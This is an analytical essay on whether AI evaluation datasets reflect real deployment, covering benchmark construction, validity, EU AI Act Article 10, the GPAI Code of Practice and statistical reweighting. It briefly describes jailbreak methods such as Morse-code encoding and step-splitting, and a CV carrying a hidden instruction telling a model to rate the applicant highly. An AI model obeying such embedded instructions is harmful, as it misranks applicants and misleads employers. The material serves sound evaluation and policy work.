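# How far evaluation datasets can represent the deployment settings of general-purpose AI models

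## What it means for a test to stand in for real use

Before developers release an AI model, they test it on fixed sets of questions, tasks and attacks. An evaluation dataset is one of these sets together with a way of scoring the model's outputs. The deployment setting is the people, places, tasks, tools and circumstances the model has to work with after release. Companies and governments treat test scores as evidence about how the model will behave in that setting, which makes sense only if the dataset resembles the setting in the respects that matter.

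Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the test data for a high-risk AI system to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting of the system's intended use. High-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or those in regulated products. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use to compare the data with, because it can do many different tasks and companies build it into many different products.

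### How test items are made and scored

A benchmark is an evaluation dataset for scoring and comparing models on a stated ability or behaviour. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands for it, and a metric that turns answers into a score. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer agrees with the stored one.

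Exact match works for sums and multiple-choice questions, but not for a letter or medical advice, where many answers would be acceptable. For those tasks, test builders write a rubric, a list of scoring levels with explicit criteria, and people or another language model apply it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, calls grading by a model "LLM-as-a-judge" in its *Best Practice* (2026). The network tells evaluators to check a sample of automatic grades against human ones. It also warns that, with automation, evaluators are tempted to favour abilities that a machine can score easily. Of the benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact match for at least some items and 17.1% used a model as judge.

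Benchmark builders take items from wherever they can get them. In the same review, 43.3% of benchmarks had new handwritten items, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks and 31.2% had items generated by a language model, with considerable overlap. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. An item's source can affect what a score measures. For example, the American mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them is therefore a poor guide to its arithmetic with awkward numbers.

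A red-teaming set is a collection of prompts or scenarios meant to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour. Its author usually starts with a request the model should refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and looks for a way around the refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes several: putting the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting it into steps that each look innocent. A grader then decides whether the model complied, and the usual score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

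Some red-teaming does not need to pass for real use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an exercise in which physicians put 222 patient questions to four public chatbots. They judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These percentages apply to the 222 questions and do not estimate how often patients receive unsafe advice in routine use.

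### Why people read the scores as evidence about use

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that benchmarks are needed because nobody can test a model on every input it will meet. It describes them as proxies that are useful to the extent that they capture enough of the deployment setting to predict performance in it.

Many decisions rely on tests as a proxy for real use. The US standards institute NIST wrote its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), for the developers, deployers and outside evaluators who run such tests. It expects buyers of AI systems to read the results, but acknowledges that these tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the general-purpose models with the most serious potential risks, accept that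 evaluations are part of assessing those risks throughout a model's life. Deployers reason less carefully about test results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that when an agent, a model that acts through software tools, does well on a benchmark, deployers naturally assume it is ready for real work.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They attribute the gap to three problems: some benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named for, some good scores do not carry over to real users, and no one can foresee every way a model can fail. They find that the tests often overstate a model's usefulness.

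### A scanner and a chatbot

The gap between testing and real use is wider in some areas than in others. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can end in blindness, and several companies sell software that looks for it in photographs of the eye. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, explain that the disease suits automatic reading because the images have a standard structure, doctors agree on the thresholds for disease, and the result leads to a clear decision about whether to refer the patient. Testers can also try the software where it will be used. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026), the trial behind the first such software that US regulators cleared to work without a doctor enrolled 900 people at 10 primary-care sites. The software caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity)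 and correctly passed 90.7% of the others (its specificity).

Researchers can also check after deployment whether a test predicted performance in real use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 4,537 patients from the roughly 600,000 whom a scanner built by Google had screened in Tamil Nadu, and had eye specialists grade the photographs again. The scanner's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4% for the two most serious grades of diabetic retinopathy. On broader definitions of the disease, it did about as well as in earlier studies elsewhere. Some of the researchers work for Google or the hospital group that uses the scanner, but the study's design is strong because the sample came from actual use.

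However, the accuracy figures exclude photographs that were too poor to grade. The scanner rejected photographs from about a fifth of patients on these grounds, with a rate of 32.5% among those over 60 and 14.9% among the rest. A narrow task also doesn't guarantee that test results will predict performance in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) examined 28 deployments, including a hospital system designed only to warn of sepsis. The system had done well in its maker's own validation but missed 67% of cases.

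The scanner only receives photographs of retinas, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such list of possible inputs, because users can type whatever they like. Mukundan and colleagues argue that this is a difference in kind. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible messages is easy. Showing that future messages will follow it is harder, since each message depends on the user's choices, the model's previous reply, the design of the interface and the work it is part of. Past conversations alone cannot settle what people will type next, so a benchmark average does not guarantee performance in use without further assumptions that someone can defend.

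They allow an exception for bounded workflows. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model only to summarise discharge notes can test it on a sample of its own notes. NIST has moved in this direction too. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. This helps the hospital a good deal but the developer much less, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model before most of the hospitals, law firms and schoolchildren have started using it.

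### Four aspects of a setting

The four adjectives in the EU rule are a convenient way to break a deployment setting into parts, even for models the rule was not designed for.

The language, laws and local facts a model has to handle depend on where it is used. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A user in Addis Ababa would have learned little from the American score. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores have probably changed.

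User behaviour is how people phrase a request, follow it up, misread the answer or persist after a refusal. For example, someone might ask about a rash and forget to mention the tablets they started last week. A test case that lists every symptom and medicine cannot show whether the model's reply would have included a question about medicines.

Function means the task and the tools. A model may give sound advice about booking a train and still fail to book one, because more can go wrong in agentic use, where the model takes many steps with tools such as a web browser. Bengio and colleagues mention agents that failed an entire task because of a pop-up advertisement.

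Context is the surrounding workflow and what is at stake in it. In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, a model summarising a patient's record changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy". This is only a wording error in a demonstration, but on a ward the next doctor may read the summary instead of the record and withhold a drug that the patient needs.

### Two kinds of validity

A test score can mislead because it lacks construct validity or external validity, two terms from measurement theory. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Its results have external validity if they hold for other people, places, tasks and times. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that external validity is an especially pressing question for AI, because users vary widely and the system under study changes quickly.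 A result can go out of date when the tested system is replaced.

A model can choose the right answers on a multiple-choice medical exam by using shortcuts in how the questions are written. Its score then lacks construct validity because it does not reflect medical knowledge. Another model may know the medicine thoroughly and still give bad advice to people who leave out half their symptoms. In that case the exam measured medical knowledge as intended, but the real problem is external validity, since the score did not predict how well the model would advise these users.

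Benchmark builders often leave construct validity and external validity unaddressed. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has an entry for external validity, where evaluators list the uses, populations and settings that their test represents poorly. The EU code requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

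### Mirror, range and worst case

Resemblance to the deployment setting can mean several things, and people who call a dataset "representative" often do not say which. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviews these meanings, starting from a catalogue that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller drew up in 1979. Two of the meanings conflict. A representative sample may be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it may include at least one case from every relevant group, regardless of how common each group is.

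Besides mirroring typical use or covering the range of use, a dataset for testing AI models may probe the worst case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring developers to test with methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected context of use.

The Indian eye clinics show how the choice of test set affects what can be measured. In the sample that Brant and colleagues drew, 3.7% of gradable photographs showed one of the two most serious grades of disease. A test set of 100 photographs that mirrored the clinics would contain three or four such eyes, far too few to learn how often the scanner misses them. A set with equal numbers of all five grades, from no disease to the most serious, would contain 40, which would serve that purpose well. But it would overstate how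 often the scanner is right when it reports serious disease. In the clinics, about half of the patients whom the scanner placed in the serious grades belonged there. In the balanced set, about 95% would, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A health service that used the second figure to plan specialist appointments would greatly underestimate how many would go to patients without serious disease. A set made up only of blurred photographs of elderly patients would help find where the scanner fails, but it would not show how often the scanner misses serious disease in the clinics or how often it is right when it reports it.

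A sample of ordinary chatbot conversations contains very few attempts to build a weapon, so a clean result on it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone who is trying to build one. Hardly any user will ever send a bomb request in Morse code, so the failure rate on a set of such requests cannot represent the risk to the public. Evaluators can sometimes convert one kind of result into another by reweighting, which means counting each kind of case as often as it occurs in use, but they need to know how often that is.

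Mirroring also becomes impractical as the setting grows. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could balance only one attribute at a time, because some combinations of race and gender had too few pictures. Twenty languages, ten kinds of task and five kinds of user make 1,000 combinations, without counting differences in tools or stakes. Dataset builders sometimes just assert that their data is representative. In 2021, one team said its set of time-related questions was representative of all possible information of that type because the team had sampled it from long Wikipedia passages.

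## The EU rule on what test data must reflect, and where it stops

Calling a dataset representative means little until its builder has said what it represents. Article 10 of the EU AI Act fills that gap for high-risk systems by tying the test data to the system's intended purpose, which the provider has to state. (A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.)

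### What Article 10 requires of testing data

The European Commission's *Article 10*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the current wording. Four of its paragraphs are relevant to testing.

Paragraph 2 covers how a provider manages its data, and point (d) requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For example, a company might test a hiring tool by checking whether it picks the same candidates as human recruiters did in the past. This assumes that the recruiters' choices measure how suitable the candidates were. If the recruiters undervalued women who had taken a career break, a tool with the same bias would score well. Point (d) does not forbid such a test, but the company has to state the assumption, which others can then challenge.

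Point (h) requires the provider to identify any gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. If hardly any of the test applications came from people over 55, the company would need to notice this and decide what to do, for instance collect more applications from that age group.

Paragraph 3 requires testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends the system to be used on. For a hiring tool, these are the applicants, not the recruiters who operate it.

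A provider may meet these criteria with several datasets together. This is useful because, as the Indian eye clinics showed, a set that mirrors ordinary use can contain too few rare cases to measure errors on them. The maker of a hiring tool could use one set that mirrors the normal flow of applications and another with extra applications from small groups. Paragraph 3 contains no method for combining the two results into one judgement.

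Paragraph 4 requires datasets to "take into account" characteristics particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, "to the extent required by the intended purpose". The Commission's summary on the same page is stricter, requiring datasets to "reflect" those characteristics, but it has no legal force. Under the binding text, a provider may consider a feature of the setting and conclude that the purpose does not require it in the test data. A company that sells a hiring tool only in Portugal could argue that its test data needs no Brazilian CVs, but the argument would fail if Portuguese employers received many applications from Brazilians.

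Paragraph 6 covers high-risk systems developed without model training, such as programs that apply hand-written rules. Article 10 still applies to these systems, but only to their testing data.

It is also unclear whether this paragraph covers products that companies build on someone else's model. Such a company may train nothing itself, but the model in its product has been trained extensively. A lawyer could therefore put the product under paragraph 1, which covers systems that use training techniques, or under paragraph 6. The testing data must meet the same criteria either way.

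### Whether a public benchmark counts as testing data

*Article 10*, an annotated edition of the law, sets the Act's definitions beside the text. Testing data are data used to evaluate an AI system independently and confirm its expected performance before the provider puts it on the market or into service. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a company that advertises its hiring tool for every job in every EU country widens the purpose that its test data must fit.

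Whether a benchmark counts as testing data under this definition depends on who runs it, on what, and when. If the developer of a general-purpose model runs GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on the bare model, Article 10 does not apply, even if the developer publishes the score prominently. This is because the Act distinguishes models from systems, and the definition covers only the evaluation of systems. If the maker of a hiring tool ran the same problems on its finished product to confirm that it worked, the problems would arguably become testing data. They would then fail paragraph 3, because school mathematics is not relevant to choosing between most applicants.

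The definition does not specify what an "independent" evaluation must be independent of. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft European standard on datasets, which includes a section on the "semantic independence of testing data". The phrase suggests that test items should not paraphrase the training data. Public benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text, and a company that licenses a model usually cannot check whether the model was trained on the test items.

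Red-teaming sets fit the definition less well, because red-teamers look for failures that nobody expected, while the definition covers data used to confirm expected performance. A provider could make such a set fit by stating that it expects the system to refuse certain requests, and then using the set to confirm that it does.

The definition does not cover tests run after release. For example, the photographs that Brant and colleagues regraded would not count as testing data, although they came from real use. The Act deals with monitoring after release in a separate chapter.

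### Later dates and unfinished standards

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

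The amendment made few changes to Article 10 itself. It deleted paragraph 5, which had let providers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and adjusted the references to other provisions in paragraphs 1 and 6. It left paragraph 4 and its four aspects of the setting unchanged.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The EU can list a standard in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, and a product that complies with it then has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this means the authorities have to prove that the product breaks the law. For Article 10, a harmonised standard could also give companies a way to measure whether data are "sufficiently representative".

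The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have taken much longer than planned to produce standards for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how companies manage quality. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that it was approved in June. An earlier draft drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough national votes, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

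The standard that matters most for test data, prEN 18284, is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* lists its contents as metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of data, including test data. The drafting group reviewed it in January 2026 and, as ETUC reported, hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June. In July, a data sheet from Luxembourg, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development, and in October the European Parliament's timeline gave the same status to every standard except the one on quality management.

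ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission blamed delays to the standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Davenport, who leads the working group on data, had appealed for help that June. The group was not trying to standardise the old paragraph 5, partly because its members did not know how to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a technical requirement. The phrase "sufficiently representative" looks no easier to turn into a requirement.

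Companies that want a measure now can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2025) describes the second part, which contains a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting. In early 2025, CEN consulted on adopting that part in Europe. Using it may help a company organise its evidence, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. The provider also still has to specify the population or setting against which a dataset's representativeness is measured.

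### How far lawyers agree about compliance

Until the dataset standard exists, anyone who applies Article 10 has to judge from its text whether a dataset is good enough. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how consistently people with legal training do this. Providers publish little or none of the technical documentation in which they try to show compliance, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of such documentation for invented systems with eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam proctoring. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach of one of five articles of the Act. Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and lawyers then scored each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5.

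The raters agreed moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers consider this too low for strong conclusions. Two raters, one harsh and one lenient, caused much of the disagreement, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them.

The raters disagreed most about Article 10, where the standard deviation of the three scores averaged 0.638 points, compared with 0.612 for Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. This is a modest spread on a five-point scale, so the raters did not usually read Article 10 in opposite ways. The scores cover the whole article, so they do not show whether geographic representativeness was harder to judge than errors or gaps. The raters also worked from descriptions of datasets. An inspector with access to the files could count the CVs from each country, but would still have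 to decide how many were enough.

### An intended purpose without limits

Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, because the Act deals with them in a separate chapter. But suppose a regulator tried to judge a model's benchmarks by paragraph 4, and the developer said the model's purpose was to help people with any task involving text.

The developer could argue that this purpose specifies no country, workflow, type of user or task, so nothing is particular to the setting and the benchmarks have nothing specific to reflect. The regulator could reply that the purpose includes every country, workflow, type of user and task, so the test data must cover them all, from tax questions in Finland to medical advice in Ethiopia. Both arguments fit the wording "to the extent required by the intended purpose" because the purpose has no bounds.

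As a compromise, the regulator might ask that test data reflect only the main uses the developer could foresee. That is sensible, but it requires some agreement on what those uses are and how often each occurs, and a product that accepts any message has no settled deployment distribution.

The definition also gives the provider control over the standard its own data must meet, because the provider writes the statement of purpose. A narrower statement requires less test data. Counting sales material limits this control somewhat, since a company that wants customers has a reason to describe its product broadly. But with a broad description of a general-purpose model, the provider again faces the regulator's impossible list.

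The difficulty is smaller when another company builds the model into a product with a specific use. That company can state the product's purpose, and Article 10 can then apply as usual.

### A general-purpose model inside a hiring tool

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a product of this kind. Their recruitment system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job and ranks the applicants to make a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. Several of these stages use a general-purpose model from another company, and the tool maker does not train the model further.

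The Act makes the tool maker responsible for meeting the high-risk rules. Suppose the maker sells its tool to employers in Italy and Poland and has to assemble testing data that take the whole setting into account.

The geographical aspect calls for Italian and Polish applications, with the degrees, job titles and employers found in each country. The model maker can supply scores for each language, but a good general score in Polish would not show whether the tool undervalues a Polish vocational diploma when it compares two applicants. To test this, the tool maker needs CVs from employers in both countries. Until it has customers in Poland, it may have to commission or generate CVs, and then state under paragraph 2(d) why it assumes they resemble real ones.

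The context includes the vacancies, the number of people who apply for each, and what happens to those the tool ranks low. A tool that reliably places the best applicant among the top twenty is useful to a recruiter who reads twenty applications but nearly useless to one who reads five. Employers know these details, and the tool maker can ask for them in a pilot project, but the model maker normally has no contact with the employers.

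The behavioural aspect covers applicants and recruiters. Applicants write CVs in many layouts and styles, which is why extracting information from them remains difficult, as Punzi and colleagues note. An applicant might also hide an instruction in the file for the model to give a high rating. The model maker can test its model against hidden instructions in all kinds of documents, and the tool maker can collect CVs. But CVs don't show whether recruiters look beyond the first few names on a shortlist, so someone has to watch recruiters use the tool to find out.

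As for function, the model maker may have benchmarks that test how well its model extracts information from documents. But how applicants are scored depends on the tool maker's choices. Punzi and colleagues describe some systems that calculate the similarity between the two lists of numbers, and others that ask a language model directly for a recommendation. Two tools built on the same model could therefore rank the same applicants differently, so the tool maker has to test its own complete process and repeat the test whenever the model maker replaces the model.

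The tool maker and the employers hold most of the data that Article 10 calls for. The model maker could contribute useful tests of language, document reading and resistance to hidden instructions, and paragraph 3 would let the tool maker combine these with its own tests. To combine them responsibly, the tool maker has to know what the model maker's tests contained.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to give tool makers documentation about the model (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). On request, they also agree to supply any further information that a tool maker needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This commitment covers only information and leaves room for trade secrets, so a model maker could describe its tests in a few pages and keep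 the test items private.

Punzi and colleagues expect gaps in this flow of information to make it harder for tool makers to gather evidence of compliance. They expect the gaps to also affect employers who try to oversee the system and the applicants it ranks.

### What applies to the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose reach or effects on health, safety, security or fundamental rights could be felt across the EU market. Since August 2025, their makers have had to evaluate them and deal with the systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it does not bring a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested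 any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

Under the Code, evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that a company can use the results as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The Code does not specify how a company must demonstrate this, since the right evidence will differ between risks and methods. It suggests documenting the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it differs from the real-world context.

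The Code also requires evaluators to match the setting in which the model is expected to be used, for example by giving it equivalent tools and supporting software. They must consider the products the company plans for the model, as well as known products built on similar models unless the company can rule out a similar use. They must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If criminals could make a model better at hacking by connecting it to specialised software, testers should connect it too.

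These requirements apply only to systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, and the Code includes risks to non-discrimination among the examples to consider. A model maker could therefore decide that biased hiring through its model is a systemic risk and test for it under these requirements, but it is not one of the four compulsory risks. The Code also allows lighter evaluations between full assessments, and these do not have to meet the external validity requirement.

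The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Point of comparison | Article 10 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers of high-risk systems | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Code binds only its signatories) |
| What they test | The finished system | The model, with tools and software that match expected use |
| Which setting matters | The setting of the intended purpose, in four aspects | The expected use context and the abilities of likely misusers |
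| How good the match must be | Data must be "sufficiently representative" | Results must be usable as a proxy for behaviour outside the test |
| Groups of people | Data need suitable statistical properties for the people on whom customers use the system | No similar rule for test data |
| Known mismatches | Providers identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them | Companies may document how the test diverges from the real context |
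| Evidence after release | Outside the definition of testing data | Companies monitor the model, including in their own products |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | In draft | Not requested as of October 2026 |

The main difference is that Article 10 concerns the data, while the Code's requirement concerns the conclusion a company draws from the results. A set of questions about making pathogens looks nothing like a sample of ordinary conversations, so it would fail any requirement to mirror typical use. It could still satisfy the Code if the answers were a good guide to how much the model would help someone trying to make a pathogen. The Code's approach suits models with no single purpose, because the company can choose one risk at a time and describe the setting in which it would arise.

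The evidence the Code suggests, though, is weaker than its definition requires. A company might record that it tested its model in short English conversations, while many users hold long ones in other languages. That record would be honest and useful but would not show that the test results predict how the model behaves in those long conversations. To show that, the company would need to compare the results with the model's behaviour outside the test, which the Code does not require before release.

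The maker of the hiring tool must have suitable testing data but knows little about the model. The model maker knows much more, but its duty to show external validity covers systemic risks, which probably don't include mistakes in ranking Polish applicants.

### Whether to extend Article 10 to model evaluations

The best reason to apply Article 10's criteria to the evaluation of general-purpose models is that tool makers rely on the results. When a company chooses a model for its hiring tool, published benchmark scores are often the first evidence it sees. If the model maker had to state what each benchmark was meant to represent and where its data had gaps, the tool maker would know what it still had to test. This would also save work, because the model maker could document each benchmark once instead of leaving every company that builds on the model to find out for itself. The four aspects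 of the setting would also make the Code more precise, because model makers would have to say whether their tests differ from real use in place, context, behaviour or function.

One objection is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems already excessive and the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic. Anyone who agrees will not want to extend those demands to more companies. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, and that such costs can reach 17% of an AI project's total. The estimates date from 2021, three years before the EU published the final law. The developer of a leading model could easily afford €7,500, but that estimate is for one system with a stated purpose. Assessing a general-purpose model against every purpose it might serve would cost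 far more, and nobody could say when the assessment was complete.

Requiring developers to show that their data are representative of use could also make the tests worse, because they might focus on mirroring everyday conversations and neglect tests for rare dangers. Paragraph 3 reduces this risk by letting providers combine datasets, but developers would still need to know how much of each kind to include. They cannot yet rely on the European standard for that because it is unfinished.

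These objections apply mainly to paragraphs 3 and 4, which depend on a bounded purpose. They are much weaker against the duties in paragraph 2 to state assumptions and identify gaps. The developer of a benchmark like GSM8K can write that it represents short, school-level arithmetic problems without knowing who will use the model. Lawmakers would have to reword point (h), since it refers to gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, but a developer could list the languages, tasks and kinds of user that its benchmarks leave out. Extending just these two duties would take little work. The maker of the hiring tool could then see whether anyone had tested the model on Polish CVs, though not how well it handles them.

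The American approach is closer to this limited version than to the whole of Article 10. NIST publishes guidance for voluntary use, including a 2024 profile on the risks of generative AI. Its more recent draft method starts from an organisation's own objectives. This also works for a model with no single purpose, because the evaluator has to decide what the test is for. But an organisation can choose objectives that its model will easily meet, and NIST cannot require harder ones.

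## What must be true for a test average to predict use

Elementary probability makes Article 10's phrase "sufficiently representative" more exact by showing what an evaluator must know about real use before treating a test average as a forecast.

### The average in the test and the average in use

Let x stand for an input to the model, such as a question, and h(x) for the chance that the model fails on it. This is a chance because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Two distributions say how often each input occurs. Following Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, call the distribution in the test Q and the one in deployment P. Then, adding up over all inputs:

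average failure rate in the test = Σ Q(x) h(x)

average failure rate in use = Σ P(x) h(x)

A test estimates the first average, while buyers and regulators want to know the second. The error bars beside a published score do not cover the difference. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of a 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the exact questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the builder's choice of questions. But the wider population is defined by its similarity to the benchmark, so it still follows Q. If P is different, a larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of the average under Q but does not reduce the gap between that average and the one under P.

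The averages can differ even when the test includes everything users meet. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose longer planks are more dangerous. If half the planks are 2 metres long and half are 8, an inspector who averages over planks gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long planks, so the average plank underfoot is 6.8 metres long. Here Q weights all planks equally, while P weights them by length. Gans infers that benchmark averages understate the risk users face, but that holds only if benchmark builders sample as the inspector does. A builder who collected hard questions could make a model look worse than it is in use.

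### Reweighting the test

If an evaluator knows both distributions, there is a simple correction. Multiplying and dividing each term of the second average by Q(x) gives:

Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The average in use is therefore the test average with each item weighted by P(x)/Q(x). Statisticians have used such weights since at least 1952 (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, *Beyond Reweighting*, 2024).

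Take an invented test of 1,000 questions, mostly in English, for a chatbot that people use equally in English and in other languages.

| Kind of question | Share of test (Q) | Share of use (P) | Weight (P/Q) | Failure rate (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 1% |
| Other languages | 10% | 50% | 5 | 8% |

The test average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%, while the rate in use is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%. The rate in use can be recovered from the test results by weighting each one by its share in use divided by its share in the test. These weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, which give 0.9 × 0.56 × 1% + 0.1 × 5 × 8% ≈ 4.5%.

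The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on only 100 questions. A standard rule of thumb calculates the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares, which gives about 360 for these 1,000 questions. That figure is too high here, because the rule assumes that results vary equally in both groups, and they vary more in the other languages. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 230 randomly chosen uses, with a margin of error of ±2.7 percentage points.

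Real benchmarks often carry even less information because builders write many items from one template. Kaur gives the usual correction, dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 items per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 items count as about 290 independent items.

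### Three conditions

Reweighting gives the right answer only if every kind of case in use also occurs in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a deployment-weighted score, because weights cannot make up for cases that the test lacks. Suppose that 20% of the chatbot's use consists of questions about photographs, which the test lacks, and the rest splits evenly between English and other languages. The covered part contributes 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.6% to the failure rate. Questions about photographs could add nothing, if the model never fails on them, or 20 percentage points, if it always does, so the true failure rate is between 3.6% and 23.6%.

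The width of this range equals the share of use that the test does not cover, so a million more text questions would not narrow it. An evaluator could lower the top of the range to 7.6% by assuming that the model fails on no more than a fifth of the photographs, but that assumption would need its own evidence. In the extreme case that Kaur describes, the failures occur on inputs that are very common in use but almost absent from the test, so even a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

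The evaluator must also know P. If English made up 70% of use instead of half, the rate would be 3.1%, and if it made up 30%, the rate would be 5.9%. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights a model's results on an old benchmark to predict its score on a new one. It can estimate how common each sort of prompt is because the new benchmark's prompts are available in advance. An evaluator predicting use doesn't yet have the messages that users will send.

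Finally, h must be the same in the test and in use. If the test's other-language questions are polished translations of exam questions, while users write in dialect with spelling mistakes, the model might fail on 15% of those users' questions instead of 8%. The overall failure rate in use would then be 8%, but the test average would still be 4.5%, even with correct weights.

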